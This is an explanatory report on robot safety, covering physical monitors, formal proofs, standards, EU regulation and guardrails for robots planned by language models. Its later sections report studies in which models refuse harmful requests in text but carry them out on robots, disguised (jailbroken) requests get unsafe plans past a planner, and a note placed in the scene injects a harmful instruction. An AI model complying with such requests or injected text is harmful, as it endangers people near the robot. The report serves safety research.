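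Sharp objects matter most where people work so close to a robot arm that it cannot stop every time someone comes near. Engineers can then allow contact but limit its force. A push of 100 newtons exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a smooth surface of 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 through a screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres. A force limit that is safe for an empty gripper may therefore be unsafe when a general-purpose robot picks up a screwdriver.

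Other hazards cause harm only after the arm has moved away. For example, a badly stacked pallet can topple an hour later, and a monitor that detects people near the arm would not prevent that.

### Safe-ROS: a proof for a mobile robot

On a mobile robot, the scanner travels with the machine, and its zones have to grow with speed. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* points to a warehouse standard for this, ISO 3691-4:2023, which covers driverless industrial trucks such as autonomous mobile robots.

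Research robots often lack the separate safety hardware found in factories. Many run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software for connecting a robot's programs, and its developers did not design it for certification. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds an independent safety function to such a robot. The robot, a small four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, is intended to inspect nuclear storage sites in Britain. Its planner is the standard ROS navigation software, which uses no neural network in this demonstration but relies on estimates of the robot's position that can be wrong.

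The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. One cycle works as follows:

1. The LiDAR measures the distances to surrounding objects.
2. A Java program takes the smallest distance. If it is below 5 centimetres, the program passes the fact "too close" to the safety agent.
3. The agent, which consists of a single rule, sends a stop signal and records that the robot has stopped.
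4. A small program between the planner and the motors replaces the planner's speed command with zero. When no stop signal is active, it forwards the planner's commands unchanged.

The researchers wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals. A model checker then explored the agent's possible behaviours and confirmed the property

G(too_close → F stopped),

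where G means "always" and F means "eventually". In words, whenever the agent believes that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it later believes that the robot has stopped. With a second tool, Dafny, the researchers proved that a model of the program in step 4 outputs zero speed whenever a stop signal is active.

The proved property is weaker than the requirement, partly because "eventually" sets no deadline, which the model checker cannot express. At half a metre per second, the robot covers the 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so it could satisfy the property and still stop too late to avoid a collision. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave timing to future work.

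The property also concerns the agent's beliefs. The agent records "stopped" as soon as it sends the signal, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. The environment that the researchers publish for the model checker generates "stopped" at random and never generates "too close". If the full program does the same, the property is trivially true because its condition never arises.

The tests cover some of what the proof omits. In a simulated nuclear store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety function stopped it so often that the researchers adjusted the planner to keep farther from obstacles, but the function still intervened several times. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped in every case. The tests show that the mechanism works, but not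 how reliably, because the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the stopping distances.

The main weakness compared with a factory installation is that the planner and safety function are not separate. They share one LiDAR and one computer with an uncertified operating system. The researchers chose this setup for a demonstration and would separate the two in a final version.

They also state that they have not formally established the safety of the whole system. Their proof leaves out sensor errors, delayed messages and imperfect motors, and a robot that stops in a hazardous place may not be safe. While the stop signal is active, the robot cannot carry out any command, even one to back away, so a robot that stops beside a wall may need someone to free it.

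Benjumea and colleagues admit that a simple hardware switch could do the same job as their agent. They want to verify more complex fallbacks that a switch cannot perform, such as driving back to a door. That would be worth the effort in a nuclear store, where a stranded robot is hard to retrieve. However, the fallback would then need a map and a working position estimate, which are also the parts of the planner that they don't trust.

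### Robots that fall when the power is off

Cutting the power is a good last step for an arm with brakes, but a two-legged robot uses its motors to stay upright and collapses without power. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall lost power 1.09 metres from a person, a distance the factory formula allows, it could fall on them.

The standard for electrical equipment on machines distinguishes three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts the power at once. In category 1, it keeps the power on until it has stopped, then cuts it. In category 2, it stops and leaves the power on. A humanoid normally needs category 1 or 2, and both require much more equipment to be working than category 0.

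A walking robot cannot simply halt in mid-stride. In the simplest model of walking, the robot is a single mass that stays at height z above the floor and moves at speed v. To come to rest with one step, it must put its foot a distance

v√(z/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, that is about 0.3 metres. If a pallet or someone's foot is already there, the robot has to find a different step or several shorter ones. Its recoverable set therefore depends on the floor around it as well as on its speed and distance from people.

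A humanoid also takes longer to stop. If it needs a full second to stop from 1 metre per second, and everything else in the factory example stays the same, the required distance grows from 1.09 to 2.56 metres. Leaving room for it to fall over at the end of the stop adds another 1.7 metres, for a total of 4.26 metres. Few workplaces have that much space to spare around every robot, and the total doesn't include how far the person walks during the fall.

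The fallback has to keep the robot balanced, with whatever it is carrying, until it reaches a posture such as kneeling or sitting in which it is safe to cut the power. This requires motors, a battery, joint sensors and a sense of which way is up, and the robot may fall if any of these fails. This complexity conflicts with the condition that the monitor and fallback be simple enough to verify. The conflict is worse if the robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning, as many do, because the fallback then relies on a neural network, and verifying the simple monitor above it does little to show that the robot is safe.

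Designers can avoid part of the problem by giving the robot a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, or by making it light so that a fall does less damage. They can also keep people out of its reach. In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop and a dedicated safety controller for its Digit humanoid. Its early warehouse customers had Digit work in areas closed to people. The stop category specifies the order in which the robot stops and loses power, but not how likely it is to stay on its feet. Until a maker can show how often its robot falls during such a stop, closing the area to people is the more convincing protection.

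### A standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not help much. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reported that most of them assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when standing still. BSI, the British standards body, explains that standards do not fully cover balancing robots in industry because the one for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

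ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, a full text that the experts writing it were reviewing and could still change. According to ISO, it covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability and any number of legs, wheels or arms. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, writes in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work started in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in about mid-2028.

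DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the German entry for the planned European version of the standard, excludes nuclear environments, loads such as molten metal or acids, and humanoids in shops or homes. Makers who sell humanoids before 2028 have to work out the requirements from a general risk assessment, because they can't point to a standard that specifies how a stop should work.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

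The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) sets the conditions for selling any of these robots in Europe. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. (The first printed version said 14 January; IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the correction.) Under the regulation, software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately.

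Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The European Parliament lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the outside body assesses only the built-in system.

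A learned planner does not fall into these categories merely because it has learned. What matters is whether the safety function relies on learning:

| Design | Compulsory outside assessment? |
|---|---|
| Learned planner with a conventional scanner and safety controller | No, unless the machine is in another listed category |
| Learned planner, and a neural network that detects people and triggers the stop | Probably, for the detector |
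| Humanoid whose safety stop relies on a learned balance controller | Probably, for the balance controller |

The "probably" is needed because the meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. A network frozen before sale no longer changes, so its behaviour arguably does not evolve. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* uses a broader reading, under which a frozen network may still qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells such assessments and would gain from the broad reading, but a manufacturer who relies on the narrow one risks having to withdraw a product.

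The regulation also affects the planner. Annex III does not allow a control system with self-evolving behaviour to take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. Compliance is nearly impossible to prove directly for a neural network, but an independent monitor that limits where the arm can go is a natural way to meet the requirement, at least for the movement space.

Whoever changes a machine, including by updating its software, must assess its conformity again if the manufacturer did not plan the change, the change creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must also cover any software updates the manufacturer already foresees. A factory that retrains a robot's planner without changing the scanner can argue that the old protection is still enough for collisions. It would be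 harder to argue that the old protection is enough if the new planner had the robot pick up knives.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of rules for AI in machines, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. Under it, the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. It instead requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without abolishing them, but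 notes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves a gap of two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person, with no record to show why. The gap is real, but it would exist even if machinery had stayed in the AI Act, because the same amendment postponed the Act's requirements for all AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Compulsory outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation still begins in January 2027. The objection will be stronger if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules.

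The amendment also clarified when AI counts as a safety component under the AI Act, which still determines which machines the new requirements will cover. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A planner could qualify under the second condition, since its failure can cause a robot arm to hit someone.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendment, classify AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, if a monitor reliably stops the arm, the planner is arguably not a safety component with respect to collisions. An AI safety component is high-risk under this part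 of the Act only if the product also needs an outside assessment.

Together, the rules give manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. A manufacturer that pairs a learned planner with a conventional scanner can usually avoid the outside assessment, the dispute over "self-evolving" and the uncertainty about the 2028 requirements. Keeping learning out of the safety function is also good engineering for a fenced arm or a warehouse robot that can safely stop for anything in its way.

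The incentive is less helpful where a learned detector would protect people better. Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a camera and a neural network that recognises a worker leaning over the scanner's beam. The scanner would still work as before, and the network could only make the robot stop more often. But because the addition is meant to prevent injuries, it may count as a safety function and require an outside assessment. The manufacturer would have less paperwork if it left the addition out.

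## Robots that take their plans from language models

A factory scanner can stop a robot arm before it hits anyone, but robots can also do harm without a collision. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show an arm dropping a phone into a bowl of water, and point out that a collision-free path can still end this way. A mobile robot can also do harm by parking in front of a fire exit. A distance monitor would not detect the problem, and its usual fallback, braking to a standstill, would keep the robot there.

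These hazards matter more now that general-purpose language models choose robots' actions. The model receives an instruction in ordinary language, along with camera images or a map, and replies with actions such as "go to the store" or "pick up the can". Other software turns each action into movement. Nobody can list in advance every instruction people might give such a robot.

### Refusals in text and on a robot

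Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when they control a robot. They gave seven recent models five instructions, most of which sound ordinary. One was to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air. Another was to pour two cleaning products into one cup, which produces toxic gas.

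The models refused 73% of the requests in text. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, they refused 19%, and in 612 similar trials on a physical robot they refused 18%. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text and none on the physical robot. Each task had only one wording, and a language model judged the simulated runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

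Zhu and colleagues measured harm rather than refusals, including potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Across 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, six current models had harm rates from 9% to 77%. A model's training to refuse is part of the planner, so it cannot replace an independent check.

### RoboGuard: from general rules to logic

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, put a check on meaning outside the planner. Their system, RoboGuard, works as follows:

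1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes general rules in English. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.
2. As the robot drives around, its mapping software builds a map of regions and objects, including which regions connect and which people and objects are in each.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step about what each rule means in these surroundings, and writes the result in temporal logic. It never sees the user's instruction.
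4. A conventional program combines the formulas and converts them into a state machine, which records whether a sequence of actions has broken a rule.
5. The program runs the planner's proposed actions through the state machine. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out.

Suppose the rule is "never enter the room where people are working", and the map shows two people in the workshop. The language model has to work out that the rule now applies to the workshop. It can then write

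G ¬goto(workshop),

where G again means "always" and ¬ means "not". The state machine for this formula has two states, "kept" and "broken", and no way back from "broken".

A user asks for a box from the store, and the planner proposes three steps:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(corridor) | Kept |
| 2 | goto(workshop) | Broken |
| 3 | goto(store) | Broken |

RoboGuard rejects the plan, which would pass without the second step. If the workers later move to the store, the language model has to write a new formula from the updated map. In one physical test, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot away from that person.

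Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last step as keeping as much of the plan as the rules allow, but their printed algorithm returns the whole plan if it passes and only the safety formulas if it doesn't. A robot that stays where it is would satisfy the workshop formula, so the planner may have to propose a new plan for the robot to get the box.

They also prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. Like the numbered argument, the proof covers every possible planner, but it says nothing about whether the formulas are right. In one of their examples, the language model reasons that the robot must not block a doorway and so must leave it "immediately". The formula it writes is

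G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)),

where F again means "eventually". Like the Safe-ROS property, the formula sets no deadline. It also describes actions instead of positions. If the checker looks only at the action in each step, a robot that drives to the doorway and then answers the user's question from there has satisfied the formula, because answering is not a "goto".

### How many unsafe plans got through

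The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They wrote 70 harmful requests, covering seven kinds of harm in ten wordings each, and tried them in three types of simulated surroundings. The baseline was the same planner without RoboGuard. Some tests disguised the requests to get past the planner's training:

| Request | Unsafe plans executed, planner alone | With RoboGuard |
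|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Disguised by a simple method | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Disguised by a stronger method | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Disguised with full knowledge of RoboGuard's workings | Not tested | 5.2% |

In the third row, RoboGuard's coverage was about 97.5%. On a wheeled outdoor robot, all 35 disguised requests led to unsafe plans without RoboGuard, and none did with it. With only 35 requests, the true rate of unsafe plans with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%, so the physical test doesn't show that RoboGuard works better outside simulation.

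RoboGuard did not stop the robot from completing any of the safe tasks. But each type of surroundings had only ten such tasks, such as counting chairs or finding a lost computer, and none required the robot to inspect a tool or approach a person. In the printed examples, RoboGuard's formulas forbid the robot to inspect a hammer or a drill because someone could use them as weapons. The same formulas would stop a robot whose job is to find tools, so the tests provide little evidence about false alarms in a workshop.

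The results also depended on how the researchers ran the language model that wrote the rules as formulas. In the office-building tests, 4.3% of disguised requests led to unsafe plans. The rate rose to 12.8% when the model wrote the formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when its answers were also made more random. The same program checked plans against the formulas throughout.

### Formulas that an expert checks

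*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design, the Safety Chip. A designer states each rule in English, a language model translates it into temporal logic, and an expert checks the translation before the monitor uses it. While the robot works, a state machine blocks any action that would break a rule, and a language model explains the violation to the planner, which then tries another action.

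The researchers tested this in a household simulator with GPT-4 as the planner and up to five rules per task. One set of rules concerned only the order of visiting rooms, while the other also covered objects. The table gives the share of runs that kept all the rules:

| Design | Room rules | Object rules |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Planner with the rules in its instructions | 56% | 56% |
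| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 100% |

Mistranslated rules also caused the robot to complete fewer tasks. With unchecked formulas, it completed 76% of the tasks under the room rules and 88% under the object rules. After the experts corrected the formulas, it completed 98% under both.

The 100% is close to what the design guarantees, since the simulator supplied the true location and state of every object. In tests on a physical robot dog with up to ten rules, the robot again followed every rule with the Safety Chip, but followed them all in only 34% of runs when the rules were in the planner's instructions. Many of the rules were arbitrary, such as turning on the coffee machine before picking up a book, so the test measures whether the robot obeys its rules, not whether the rules prevent harm.

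An expert can check a fixed list of rules once, but would have to recheck formulas that a language model rewrites whenever the map changes. As a possible compromise, the expert could approve a pattern, such as "never go to a region that contains a person", and ordinary software could fill in the regions from the map. This would remove translation errors for hazards someone has thought of, but it would not cover new hazards.

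### Routes hidden inside an action

After the planner drops the workshop step, RoboGuard accepts its plan to go to the corridor and then the store. But the action "goto(store)" specifies only the destination. In the planner that RoboGuard was tested with, the navigation software chooses the most efficient route. If that route runs through the workshop, the robot drives in among the workers while following an approved plan.

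*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving the monitor an action contract, which lists every route the navigation software might take for each action. GARV then searches the possible combinations of the robot's location, the step it has reached in the plan and the state of the rule's state machine.

Suppose the robot can get from the corridor to the store in two moves through the workshop, or in three through the lobby and the loading bay. The result depends on the contract:

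- If the navigation software always takes the shortest route, GARV rejects the plan and shows the route through the workshop.
- If the software may take either route, GARV still gives no certificate, because one of them breaks the rule.
- If GARV can make the software follow a particular route, it returns the three-move route as a safe way to carry out the plan.

A certificate from GARV means the plan obeys the stated rule on every route in the contract, according to the map. The certificate can be wrong if the map is out of date, the contract omits something the software does, or the rule is a bad translation. When GARV chooses the route itself, the certificate also depends on the robot following that route.

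The researchers first tested GARV on 28 cases with hand-written rules. In 12, they had hidden a forbidden region on the route, and GARV found it every time. It also accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected the two that were openly unsafe. This shows that the method works on these maps, but the test didn't measure how often real plans contain a hidden violation like this.

Another 14 cases used RoboGuard and its usual planner. RoboGuard wrote the correct formula for each of the four maps. Four plans led through the forbidden construction area, and RoboGuard stopped the two that named the area but not the two that named only the destination. Five more cases ended in errors because the planner and the checker used different formats for the "inspect" action. A robot would have to treat such an error as a rejection, since the checker has not approved the plan.

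In 16 further cases designed to test choices between routes, GARV gave the expected result every time. Its results also matched those of an exhaustive search in 160 comparisons on small maps. On larger maps with a hazard on the shortest route, it found a safe route in 72 of 90 tests and correctly reported that none existed within the permitted length in the other 18. Checking a map with 100 regions typically took about two milliseconds or less.

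Deleting the hazard from the map and finding the shortest remaining route worked as well as GARV in all 90 tests, so GARV is unnecessary for finding a way around a fixed hazard. It is more useful when the navigation software may choose among several routes, or when a rule depends on what the robot has already done, such as "pass the checkpoint before entering the laboratory". All the tests used computer maps, not physical robots.

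### Errors that the planner and the rules share

RoboGuard's planner and its rule writer both use GPT-4o, and both rely on the same map. Whether an error affects one or both depends on where it starts:

| Error | Affects the planner | Affects the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The map leaves out a person | Yes | Yes |
| The language model doesn't know an object is dangerous | Yes | Yes, if both use the same model |
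| A user talks the planner into doing harm | Yes | No |
| The language model writes "eventually" instead of "immediately" | No | Yes |

The separation works best against a user who manipulates the planner, because the rule writer never receives that user's words. It is weaker if the manipulation can change the map. RoboGuard's planner can query a vision model about an object and add the answer to the map, so a misleading sign in the room might influence both the plan and the rules. Zhu and colleagues test a similar case, in which a note in the scene contains a request for the robot to put a power bank in water.

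The same model can make different mistakes in different uses. Sun and colleagues gave the models the same list of objects in two settings. When the models only had to write a plan, they refused to put the compressed-air can on the burner in 51 of 70 samples and refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70. When they controlled the robot, they never refused either task. A separate text call to the same model may therefore catch a hazard that the model ignores while it is moving the arm.

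The transcripts suggest which errors this would catch. In some runs, the model recognised the objects but did not consider what would happen. In 174 runs where models complied with the burner request, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these dangers in text. A second call could help in such cases. In other runs, the model mistook one object for another, and a rule writer that receives the same wrong label will make the same mistake. Even in text, the models agreed to the burner request in 19 of 70 samples, so a different model or a human-written list of dangerous objects would still be useful.

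In all these cases, the engineers have proved only the comparison between the plan and the formulas correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends using language models to draft specifications but not to validate them, and using other tools to check the drafts for consistency. A simple check of this kind might have caught a flaw in one of RoboGuard's printed examples. The formula for the rule about hazardous areas forbids "construction_1", but the accompanying description calls the region "construction_area_1". If these are the same place, the formula forbids nothing. The robot would still have stayed out, but only because a person was there and another formula kept it away from people.

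### A physical monitor below and a check on meaning above

Robot developers increasingly combine semantic safety checks, which judge whether an action is safe in its context, with conventional physical protection. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its first Gemini Robotics models, it said the reasoning model could work with low-level controllers that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep a robot stable. Google DeepMind (2026) again recommends a layered approach in its documentation for a later model that runs on the robot itself, with a reasoning model responsible for semantic safety.

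The newest reasoning model also performs some functions of a physical monitor. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close, which she calls a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. Those standards also limit how often the stop may fail, but the announcement gives no failure rate. Google DeepMind states in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that a similar feature in an earlier model is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory would still need its scanner and safety controller.

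The evidence for each part of such a design is different:

| Part | What it can prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller with its own sensors | Collisions, excessive speed or force | A guarantee, if the sensors, brakes and assumed limits hold |
| Logic check | Plans that break a formula | A proof that depends on the formulas, the map and the routes |
| Language model that writes rules or judges actions | Harm that depends on what objects are and how people use them | A measured rate on test cases |

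Google DeepMind (2026) cites improved benchmark scores as evidence that the reasoning model is safe, which belongs in the last row. *LEASH* belongs there too. It puts three learned checks around the planner: one reviews the instruction, one reviews each action, and one reviews steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper. Each check assigns a safety score and allows anything that scores above a threshold. With these checks, all six planners did less harm, and four did none on the physical robot. However, the physical test had only 13 tasks. The planner and the checks also follow the same written safety policy, so they may all miss a hazard that the policy leaves out.

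Speed limits the use of such checks. In early trials, a general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds to judge one action, and a task needed ten or more judgements. Zhu and colleagues therefore used faster models that return only a score or a choice. Even those would be a poor replacement for a scanner that has to stop a robot arm within a fraction of a second.

*LEASH* also has no trusted fallback for a rejected action. It returns control to the planner, which proposes something else, so the score threshold has to keep rejecting unsafe actions over repeated proposals. Stopping is not always safe, because the robot may be holding a pan over a child. A check on meaning needs a safe way to end each task, such as putting the pan down on a clear surface, and for many tasks nobody has verified one.

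Engineers can sometimes turn a hazard that depends on the meaning of a place or object into a physical rule. If they know where a building's fire exits are, they can define the floor in front of each one as a forbidden zone, and a safety controller with a reliable position estimate can keep the robot out. The rule about fire exits then has the same kind of guarantee as a speed limit.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system designed to create such zones automatically. A language model that can interpret images might recognise a wet-floor sign and decide that the robot should avoid the area around it. Other software locates the sign on the map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of the zone. In tests, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason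 about the surroundings.

CORE's guarantee is probabilistic and requires the robot to detect each hazard before entering its zone. Taking more images may not help much, because a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is often hard to recognise in the next. The researchers allow for this in their calculation and set aside part of the permitted risk for scenes that the language model cannot interpret.
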